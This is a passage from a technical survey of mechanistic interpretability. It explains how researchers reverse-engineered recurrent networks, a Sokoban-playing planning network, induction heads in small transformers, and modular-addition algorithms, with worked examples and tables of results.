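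Lakretz and colleagues then traced what controls the two units. Unit 1150 becomes active at the subject and inactive after the verb. Its exceptionally large weights onto units 776 and 988 push the gate on the old contents towards 1 and the gate on new input towards 0, so both units hold what they have stored. While active, unit 1150 moves the eigenvalue of each number cell close to 1. They also found a second, more distributed code, in which ten other units stored the number of the most recent noun. Ablating these units together harmed performance on simple sentences, which ablating any single unit had not done. An analysis confined to units 776 and 988 would therefore miss how the network handles simple sentences.

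### Where linearisation goes wrong

Fixed-point analysis has two practical weaknesses. The search finds a set of points but doesn't determine which one to use at a given moment, so analysts usually take the nearest. Small errors also build up when the linear approximation runs for many steps, as they did on the reviews.

Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train a linear approximation together with the network. A small auxiliary network takes the current state and proposes a point e at which to linearise. A second copy of the hidden state then evolves only by the linear equations at e. Training rewards task performance and adds two penalties, one when e is not a fixed point and one when the copy strays from the real state. The resulting approximation runs through whole trials without restarting,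 and its error is still much lower than that of standard linearisation restarted from the true state at every step.

But this extra training can change the network. On the three-bit task, an ordinary GRU had stable points with saddles between them, as in Sussillo and Barak's network. After joint training, it had eight clusters of barely stable points and no saddles. The same change happened when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the trained ordinary GRU's weights. On another task, where a cue selects which of two noisy signals to add up, joint training left the solution essentially unchanged. With or without it, the network had a line attractor for each cue, on which only the relevant signal had a lasting effect. Researchers explaining an existing network should therefore search for its fixed points separately and check that they match those of the jointly trained version.

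The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, unless some eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, as in a perfect line attractor. Smith and colleagues report that this exception has caused few problems in practice. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) directly tests a prediction from the eigenvalues in reasoning networks that apply the same update repeatedly until their state settles. The researchers used the Jacobian to identify a slow oscillation, damped or removed it once, then let the unmodified network continue. The network settled sooner, by about as much as the linear theory predicted.

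### Codes that have no direction of their own

Many methods assume that each piece of stored information has its own direction, or small set of directions, in the hidden state. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception in GRUs trained to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order.

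The smallest GRUs stored all symbols in the same space but at different scales, with later symbols smaller. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. As an analogy, suppose a network stores the sequence 3, 7, 5 as the decimal 3 + 0.7 + 0.05 = 3.75. We can read the first digit easily, but we have to subtract it before we can read the second. No direction corresponds to "the second digit", because all three digits lie on one axis. To change the second digit from 7 to 2, we would subtract 0.5. Similarly, each time the GRUs output a symbol, they receive it back as input and remove it from the state, which exposes the next symbol.

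They tested three accounts of how the hidden state encodes the sequence by editing the hidden state and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. One linear account gives each position its own dimensions, and the other gives each pair of neighbouring symbols its own. To test these, they trained a rotation of the hidden state to separate those dimensions, then replaced the values in them with values from another run. For the onion account, they learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position. To swap one symbol for another, they subtracted the old symbol's vector from the new one's, multiplied the difference by the scale for that position, and added the result to the hidden state.

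| Hidden units | Dimensions per position | Dimensions per pair | Scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The 64-unit networks repeated 97% of test sequences correctly, so poor task performance doesn't explain why the linear edits failed. The search succeeded on networks of similar size that didn't receive their own outputs back, so it wasn't too weak for small networks. Even nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, while a probe that removed one symbol at a time was almost always right.

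The right-hand column needs careful reading because the scaled edits also worked on large networks, which do have separate directions for each position. A successful edit therefore does not by itself prove that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think the scales can imitate the way large networks close their gates one after another. They studied only GRUs on one simple task, and onion codes suit reading a list in order rather than looking up an arbitrary item. They recognised the code from the gates, which closed gradually and together in small networks but sharply and one by one in large ones. Checking the gates is a sensible next step when a network performs well but every linear search finds nothing.

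### Noise, navigation and circuits that change over time

Fixed points can also explain little of a network's behaviour when its input constantly moves the state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks to turn random noise into sequences with the statistics of a hidden Markov model, a process that jumps at random between unseen states, each with its own output probabilities. Without input, the networks they analysed had a single fixed point rather than a stable point for each unseen state. Noise pushed the network's state away from that point and kept it circling, slowly in some regions and quickly between them.

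The researchers explained the jumps by mapping how long the state stayed in each region and then examining the weights. In a network trained on a two-state model, two groups of three "kick neurons" were just below their activation threshold when the state was at the edge of the slow regions. Two larger populations accumulated the noise and eventually pushed one group over the threshold, which moved the state to the other region. Silencing the kick neurons, or blocking the noise that reached them, trapped the state in its current region. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot. Changes to other neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

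In *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that work out their location from their own movements. They sorted units by where in space each was active, then cut the connections between groups to see how information flowed. Velocity information first reached band cells, which are active in parallel stripes of space. Band cells then updated the position together with grid cells, which are active at points on a regular lattice, and the grid cells supplied the output. This challenges the usual view in neuroscience that grid cells do most of the updating.

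*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tests whether a navigating network stores its solution in its hidden state. Networks most often took about 250 steps to converge on a good route when starting from scratch, but about 50 when given a hidden state saved from a run that had already converged. They still took about 50 when the researchers kept only the directions in the hidden state that their analysis had identified and randomised the rest.

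A recurrent network reuses the same units at every step, so a unit may matter at one step and be idle at the next. Ablating it for the whole run doesn't show when it matters. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, from 2025, therefore ablates units only during a chosen window of steps. It also computes the Jacobian along the path the state actually takes, so there is no need to choose a fixed point. In a memory task where a context signal controls the inputs, the circuit that held the memory stayed the same when the context changed, while a separate gating circuit reorganized.

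A 2026 successor, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, recovered the working circuits with high precision in artificial tasks with known mechanisms. It then applied the method to networks constrained by brain anatomy and trained on recordings from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation. In these networks, it found that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, contributed at specific times to the response to unexpected images, an effect that analyses without time resolution had missed. *PLOT* (2026) instead uses time to narrow a search. In a 16-unit GRU that adds two four-bit numbers, it first finds the step at which the hidden state holds each carry, then looks for the carry within that state.

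## Reverse-engineering planning in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have analysed one recurrent Sokoban-playing network in unusual detail, from its behaviour down to its weights. They found that its hidden state contains a plan of future moves, and they worked out from the weights roughly how the network builds and revises that plan.

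### The network and its training

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the architecture, a stack of convolutional LSTMs. Each layer's hidden state consists of 32 grids, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. To update the number at a square, a layer mainly uses the 3 × 3 patch around it, with the same small sets of weights, called kernels, applied at every square. A shortcut also gives each layer averages and maxima over the whole board. The most studied version has three layers and runs them three times, called ticks, before each move. A small non-recurrent network then turns the last layer's state into a move.

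Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an open-source copy with 1.29 million parameters. They trained it for two billion moves on levels of 10 × 10 squares with four boxes and four targets. Training adjusted the weights to increase a reward: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every move. The network had no simulator for trying out moves and no built-in search algorithm, so it must have learned any planning it does.

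### Signs of planning in its behaviour

Guez and colleagues held the agent still at the start of each level while the network kept processing the same picture, which raised performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six such thinking steps in the open-source copy raised the share of levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3% on the medium set and from 42.8% to 49.7% on the hard set.

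The extra steps provide no new information about the level, so the network must be doing something useful with the extra computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could be a search that spreads across the board. In their levels, the agent starts beside a box at the mouth of a corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen.

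The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every move reduces its reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early cycles. When they retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, standing still replaced many of the cycles. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to compute.

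### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. A probe could also predict that the push or step would never happen. Each probe read only the 32 numbers stored at that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, and letting them also read the surrounding squares hardly helped. The predictions, drawn as arrows, formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

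Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 probes read all three layers and predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Both groups also edited the hidden state to test whether the network uses this information.

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

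| Route edited | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Vectors from untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| Box's path | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

These levels were handmade and simple. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the predicted direction of a box at a single step, and the agent followed the edit in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked, because the network often did not follow edits that would trap a box. Edits to the agent's own predicted direction worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% if any alternative direction counted. In most cases the network returned to a better plan once the edits stopped.

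### Path channels

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that many of them, which they call path channels, store the plan directly, so the probes were no longer needed to read it. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Of the path channels, 20 describe box movements, 10 describe the agent's movements and 29 combine several directions.

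Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first, and then a short-term channel stores it.

To check the labels, the researchers erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing this carried-over information in all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random set of 37 path channels. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next move in 86% of cases, slightly more often than the best earlier probe did. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had given some weight to channels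 that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

### How the network builds a plan

Once the channels have known meanings, the kernels that connect them can be read as rules:

1. **Start.** Kernels that process the picture activate path channels around the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. **Extend.** In a "box right" channel, a forward kernel spreads activation one square to the right, where a pushed box would land. A backward kernel spreads it to the left, from a target towards the squares a box could come from. Weaker kernels link channels for different directions, which lets a path turn.
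3. **Stop.** Walls and targets contribute negative values that keep paths from running past them.
4. **Prune.** The extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. If a path runs into a wall, the negative value there travels back along the path and weakens it, so another path can take over.
5. **Choose.** Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. Long-term channels are exempt, which protects plans for later.

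The agent-movement channels then copy the box's path, shifted to the squares where the agent must stand to push, and add a route from the agent to the box. Another set of channels extracts the next move.

We can trace these steps on a small made-up board, with the network simplified to one channel per direction. Here # is a wall, @ is the agent, B is a box and T is a target.

```
    a b c d
  # # # # # #
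1 # @ . . . #
2 # . B . . #
3 # . . # # #
4 # . . . T #
  # # # # # #
```

At the start, "right" and "down" become active at b2, where the box is. "Right" also becomes active at c4, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target. The forward kernels then extend one path from b2 through c2 to d2 and another from b2 down to b3, while the backward kernel extends the target's path back from c4 to b4. A box pushed down from b3 lands on b4, so the downward path joins the target's path to form a complete route: down, down, right, right.

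The path through c2 has reached a dead end at d2, which has walls to its right and below it. A negative value at the wall spreads back through d2 and c2 and weakens "right" at b2. "Down" is now stronger there and suppresses the weakened "right". To push the box down, the agent has to stand at b1, so its first move is to the right.

If c3 and d3 were open, going right first would be just as short. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a board with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but one was slightly stronger and suppressed the other within a few steps. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

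They tested pruning on a larger board by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network no longer abandoned the failed path, and its plan went through the wall. They then made similar edits in 512 levels, at moments when a path was about to collapse. Editing long-term channels saved the path in 85% of cases, but editing short-term channels, where negative values also come from the competition between directions, saved it in only 49%. The evidence for pruning is therefore stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

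### Comparison with textbook search

A textbook bidirectional search explores from the starting position and from the goal until the two searches meet. It usually expands one position at a time and keeps a record of the positions it has reached. In Sokoban, a position includes the locations of the agent and all the boxes.

The network also extends paths from both ends, and its extension kernels encode where a push moves a box, which is part of the game's rules. But it extends paths for several boxes at once and stores routes across squares instead of a list of complete positions. The number of thinking steps it needs on a level is also a poor match for the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, must expand.

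Unlike a textbook search for the shortest solution, the network does not appear to keep track of path length. It usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by inserting two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

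Researchers have changed their view of whether this counts as search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this. The 2025 study found competing plans and a mechanism for choosing between them. It argues that activation strength works somewhat like a value, and that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The ablations are good evidence for competing plans, but the evidence for an internal value is weaker because activation strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each move, which is part of the training reward.

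### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their analysis as partial. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. The agent sometimes switches from one box to another to save steps, and their account doesn't explain when it does this. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The extension kernels look clean when averaged, but most of the individual kernels they plotted do not match the idealised pattern. Bush and colleagues also found puzzling behaviour in their own copy of the network. On boards with no agent, it still planned routes for the boxes, but the plan sometimes disappeared later.

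The main mechanism seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, and most of these networks also had the same pattern of inhibition between directions. All the networks had the same architecture and were trained to play Sokoban.

The account also led to a fix for one of the network's failures. The network could solve winding levels up to 15 × 15 squares, but on larger ones its paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve winding levels up to 25 × 25. It still failed on much larger boards, and stronger scaling could make the activations chaotic.

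### Why this network was tractable

The hidden state has the same layout as the board, so an analyst can display a channel as a map after correcting for a shift of up to two squares. Each kernel works the same way at every square, so interpreting it once explains its effect across the board. Individual channels are also interpretable. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a few active features, and each interpretable feature they found was already present in an individual channel.

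Without this layout, a network may not learn the same procedure. Guez and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with ordinary LSTMs, whose hidden state is a plain list of numbers. The new network solved 74% of the standard test levels, compared with 99% for the original. A fully connected LSTM gained nothing from thinking steps.

Some recurrent agents without a board-shaped state show signs of planning. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained a GRU to find food in a large simulated world and decoded its position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state. A fixed habit could also make an agent's position predictable, so this result is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban edits. *HRM-Agent* (2025) uses the way a maze-solving agent's recurrent state settles over repeated updates as evidence that the state stores the agent's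 route. An analyst must find out how the hidden state of such networks represents locations and future moves before checking the weights for rules like the extension kernels. Any such rules may be less local and harder to read.

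## Reading the weights of small transformers

In the Sokoban network, researchers could read the kernels as rules only after they worked out what the channels stood for. A small transformer is easier to start on because its inputs and outputs are tokens, which we already know. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) multiplied weight matrices together until each product related tokens to tokens, then read the entries like a table. Their transformers had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

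### What a head reads and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q produces queries, W_K produces keys, W_V extracts the information to copy, and W_O writes it into the residual stream. These matrices only ever act in pairs:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V

Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. The query-key matrix W_QK determines which positions the head attends to. For each position j that position i can attend to, the head computes the score xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights Aᵢⱼ. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head copies from each position, and the head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ to the residual stream at position i.

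In a model with one attention layer, the logits at position i are then a sum of paths from input to output:

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_U Wʰ_OV W_E tⱼ

Here tⱼ is a vector with a 1 for the token at position j and zeros elsewhere, W_E maps tokens into the residual stream, W_U maps the stream to logits, and h indexes the heads. The first path bypasses the heads, so it can use only the current token, for example to predict "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through one head.

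If we ignore position, two tables describe each head, both with a row and a column for every token. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives how strongly each token attends to each earlier token. W_U W_OV W_E gives how attending to a token changes the logit of every possible next token. Together they encode patterns such as "keep … in → mind", in which "in" attends to "keep", which raises the logit of "mind".

The tables also explain an odd kind of error. Suppose the same head handles "keep … at → bay". What the head copies from "keep" doesn't depend on the token attending to it, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

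With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the algorithm these models use, but nobody can hold all the entries in mind, so they looked for ways to summarize the tables. A head that copies should raise the logits of the tokens it attends to, which tends to give its output-value table positive eigenvalues. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. This is strong evidence but doesn't prove that a head copies, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

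### An induction head, token by token

In a two-layer transformer, a first-layer head can change the queries, keys or values of a second-layer head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, only changes to the keys mattered much, and they came from a single first-layer head that mostly attended to the previous token. The second-layer heads that used its output were induction heads.

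We can follow the circuit on the phrase "green tea with lemon and green tea with":

1. At every position, the first-layer head copies the previous token into the residual stream, as a kind of note.
2. The induction head's query encodes the current token and its keys encode the notes. It attends to the position whose note matches the current token.
3. Its output-value matrix copies the token at that position, which raises the same token's logit.

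| Position | Token | Note | Induction head attends to | Token it raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | none | start marker | none |
| 2 | tea | green | start marker | none |
| 3 | with | tea | start marker | none |
| 4 | lemon | with | start marker | none |
| 5 | and | lemon | start marker | none |
| 6 | green | and | position 2 | tea |
| 7 | tea | green | position 3 | with |
| 8 | with | tea | position 4 | lemon |

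At position 6, the head can attend to the start marker and six tokens. If the matching note scores 4 and everything else scores 0, softmax gives position 2 about 90% of the attention. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its key for "tea" depends only on "tea" and its position, not on the "green" before it.

The rule works for any tokens, which makes it easy to test. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, so that knowledge of English could not help, and the heads attended where the account predicts. They then checked the weights for the matching and copying steps, which should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and found that they did for every induction head. This check was not circular, because the researchers had picked out these heads by how strongly their keys depended on the first-layer head, and a strong dependence could have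 had either sign.

They also measured the effect of chains in which one head copies what another has already copied. They saved the attention weights from a normal run, then held them fixed while rerunning the model with some head outputs replaced by those from earlier runs, which removes chains above a chosen length. The chains contributed little in this model, though they may matter more in larger ones.

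### Induction heads and learning from context

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues call this improvement in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They investigated whether induction heads cause most of the improvement, using 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads.

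In models with at least two layers, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

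The changes in individual predictions fit this explanation. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two interventions provide evidence beyond this coincidence in timing. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which lets even a one-layer model form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. They also ablated heads in small trained models and found that, in those without MLP layers, induction heads produced almost all in-context learning.

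Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weaker for large models mainly because it includes no ablations of them. It also includes only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. A more general ability, such as combining the work of several layers, might have emerged in the same window and produced both induction heads and other mechanisms for using context. The mechanism could also change while the gap stays at 0.4. Predictions at the 50th token keep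 improving during training, so predictions at the 500th must improve too for the gap to stay the same, and those improvements might come from mechanisms other than induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, but their larger hypothesis requires the same heads to match tokens that are merely similar. They found heads that did both, so the hypothesis is plausible, but this does not show how much of a large model's in-context learning it explains.

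### Addition on a circle

MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the method of Elhage and colleagues doesn't apply to them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a small transformer with an MLP layer. The model's task was modular addition. Given a and b, it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition with p = 12.

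The transformer had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. With p = 113, there were 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got every training pair right while failing on the others, then reached nearly 100% accuracy on those too after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

The researchers looked for waves in the weights to find the algorithm. The embedding matrix gives each of the 113 numbers a vector with 128 entries. Plotting one entry against the numbers 0 to 112 gives a curve, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 numbers. An arbitrary embedding would contain all 56 possible frequencies, but the trained one contained only six at substantial strength, and the rest of the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41,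 42 and 52.

Each frequency places the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network then computes a sum in three steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights multiply these by cos(wc) and sin(wc) for each possible answer c and add the results, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).

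The logit for c is a weighted sum of these scores over the key frequencies. Each score peaks at 1 when c is the correct remainder, because a + b − c is then a multiple of p, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

For p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, step 1 gives cosines of −0.901 and −0.223 and sines of 0.434 and −0.975. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.201 + 0.423 = 0.623 and a sine of 0.782, which correspond to the angle for 1 on a circle of seven numbers. The k = 1 column below lists the scores from step 3, and the other columns repeat the calculation for the two remaining frequencies.

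| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to rank 1 first, but its neighbours 0 and 2 come close. The other frequencies have different runners-up, so adding them widens the gap from 0.38 to 3.5. Adding frequencies matters more for larger p. With p = 113, the gap from any single frequency would be only about 0.0015.

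Nanda and colleagues found each step in the weights and activations. The matrix from MLP neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance of the MLP activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance.

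They then replaced or removed parts of the network to check that it relied on this structure:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions made the network worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it, which suggests the rest was noise. These tests are good evidence for what the MLP layer computes and how the output weights use it. They tell us less about how the neurons produce the products in step 2, because Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas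 to the neurons without deriving them from the weights.

The account also explains grokking. During training, Nanda and colleagues tracked the loss with only the key frequencies kept and the loss on training pairs with those frequencies removed. The network first memorised its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, it gradually built the circular algorithm, while its test loss barely changed. Test loss fell suddenly only after the algorithm was in place, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

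### Two algorithms for the same sums

A similar network can do the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the procedure above the Clock and describe an alternative, the Pizza. They compared a standard one-layer transformer to one with constant attention weights, using p = 59.

The Clock algorithm adds angles, which requires multiplying a function of a by a function of b. Attention can do this because one input can set the weight that multiplies information from the other. With constant attention, the layer can only average the two points on the circle that represent a and b. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends on a + b, and the network computes which line it is. The possible lines divide the disc into slices, which is why this second algorithm is called the Pizza.

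The midpoint has an angle of either w(a + b)/2 or its opposite, so the network has to double the angle to get an answer. Zhong and colleagues show how absolute values can do this, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the Pizza's scores shrink as a and b get farther apart on the circle. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all have the answer 1. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22.

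In the constant-attention network, the correct logit did depend on a − b. Zhong and colleagues then restricted the embedding to one circle at a time and compared each formula with all the logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also compared how the logits respond to small changes in each input's embedding. Under the Pizza algorithm, the responses to the two inputs should be identical. Their measured similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network but 33% in the standard one. These results are strong evidence that the two networks use different algorithms, even though both give perfect answers.

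The researchers then trained many networks with different mixtures of learned and constant attention. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks used both algorithms, on different circles.

Most networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had embeddings that formed clean circles, compared with 12% or less of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Solving modular addition, or even having a circular embedding, is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned the Clock.

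### From addition to other groups

The integers under modular addition form a group, which is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each element. The reorderings of a row of objects form another group, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock to such groups. Their proposal represents each element as a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

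ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied networks trained to combine reshuffles under the same conditions but interpreted them differently, finding circuits based on cosets. A coset is a subgroup shifted by some element, such as the set of all reshuffles that move the first object to the third place. If a does that, and b then moves whatever is in the third place to the second, the answer must move the first object to the second place, whatever else a and b do. With four objects, this narrows 24 possible answers to six, and similar facts about the other objects identify the right one.

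The disagreement arises partly because the two descriptions overlap mathematically. Any pattern that depends only on an element's coset can also be written using matrix entries of certain representations, often only a few. Finding those representations in the weights is therefore evidence of group structure, but it doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. How individual neurons respond to elements of different cosets is more informative, and it favours Stander and colleagues' interpretation of the networks they studied.

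*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single description for the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits. The description is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and the answer is the number that all the cosets share.

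A prime p has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the researchers replace exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency k. In the table for p = 7, the numbers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 for k = 1, then 1, 4 and 5 for k = 2, and 1, 3 and 6 for k = 3. Only the correct answer, 1, is in all three sets.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. For p = 113, their formula implies that with six frequencies chosen at random, the correct answer has at least a 90% chance of scoring more than 0.6 above every other answer. Nanda's network used five. Across a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew logarithmically. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to learn frequencies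 that give exact cosets.

They also fitted a single wave to each first-layer neuron in many Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLP networks with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with these waves usually left accuracy intact. In the deeper layers of transformers, the fits needed terms in a + b as well as simple waves in a and b.

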